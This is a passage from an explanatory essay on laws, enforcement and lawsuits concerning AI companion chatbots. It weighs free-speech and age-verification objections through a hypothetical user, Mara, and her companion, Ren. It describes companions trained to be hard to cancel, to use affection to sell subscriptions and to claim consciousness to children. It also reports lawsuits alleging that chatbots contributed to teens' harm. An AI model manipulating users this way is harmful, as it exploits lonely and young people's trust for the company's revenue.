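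None of these laws imposes a duty of loyalty. They make the companies that build or offer a companion responsible for it, but don't specify whose interests it must serve. In California or New York, a company could comply with all of them and still train Ren to be the companion that adults find hardest to cancel.

Legislators may have had other worries. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* found that most American proposals in 2025 focused on transparency, safety protocols and young people. Both California laws are written to add to other legal duties instead of replacing them, so they leave room for the fiduciary duty that some scholars propose.

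### What regulators and courts have done

Enforcement has also been mostly about children and personal data. In the clearest finding against a companion company, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka €5 million in 2025. It found that Luka had no valid legal basis for using Replika users' data, no effective age checks and an inadequate privacy notice. It didn't rule on whether Replika had manipulated anyone.

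In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry and ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the maker of Character.AI, to explain how they test companions for harm to children, develop characters and make money from engagement. The question about money is close to the question of whose goals the agents serve. But the inquiry was a study, and its orders to provide information didn't accuse the companies of breaking the law.

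The claims in the lawsuits are much more serious, but they remain allegations unless a court has ruled on them. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that the company put profit ahead of children's safety. That month, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle cases brought by several families, so no court will decide whether those families were right.

Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in a state court that August, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to his death. OpenAI denied this in its answer to the suit but supported the law. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) quotes the company as saying the law "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools."

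### The case against regulation

In the United States, the main legal objection to regulating companions is free speech. A companion acts almost entirely through words, so a law governing its behavior largely regulates what it may say. Adults also have an interest in hearing what they choose to hear, including clingy talk from a fictional partner.

Companies have never had complete freedom over their sales talk. American law gives misleading commercial claims no constitutional protection, and it generally lets governments require short factual notices. Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that it is.

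The objection is stronger against the rule that a child's companion may not claim to be conscious. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI could be conscious, and governments don't usually forbid people to take one side of an open question. But the companion's own claim is very poor evidence either way, since its maker can train it to say whatever sells. So a rule against using the claim on children can be reasonable even if the claim might one day prove true.

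Others object that adults should choose their own companions. Most of the detailed rules leave adults' choices alone because they apply only to children, but companies then have to find out who is an adult. Adam's Law requires them to determine each user's age or give everyone the children's protections. A provider that didn't check ages would have to offer Mara a Ren with no lasting memory, so most providers will presumably check. On phones, an age bracket passed on by the operating system may be enough. In a web browser, the standard will come from California's social media regulations, which as proposed allow facial analysis or government identification but do not accept a user's own word. Eichen and Leong note that the proposed rules also allow cryptographic methods that confirm someone's age group without revealing anything else. Without such methods, people would be giving a scan of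 their face to the same company they confide in.

Rules for children can also cut them off from things they need. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said a separate California law on social media would deprive young people of "essential information and experiences." Something similar could happen to a lonely teenager whose companion stops after an hour. The chatbot law has had broader support, although business groups had reservations. In *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier draft unless legislators amended it, but called it an important step in the right direction.

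The evidence on reminders suggests a different worry, that legislators may write a remedy into law before anyone has tested it. If notices every three hours turn out to upset lonely users, New York will have to amend its statute to stop the notices. A law could instead require providers to test their notices and publish the results, though providers would be judging their own work unless an outside party checked it.

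These objections are weakest against narrow rules about money. Suppose California extended to adults its rule against framing purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going. Mara could still have the neediest companion on the market and talk to it all night, and the company could still send her a renewal notice in its own name. The company would only have to stop using Ren's affection to sell to her, and probably few people subscribe to a companion for that. But the rule wouldn't address what Ren had learned in training. Addressing that would require a regulator to examine what the company rewards, which none of the American statutes requires for adults.
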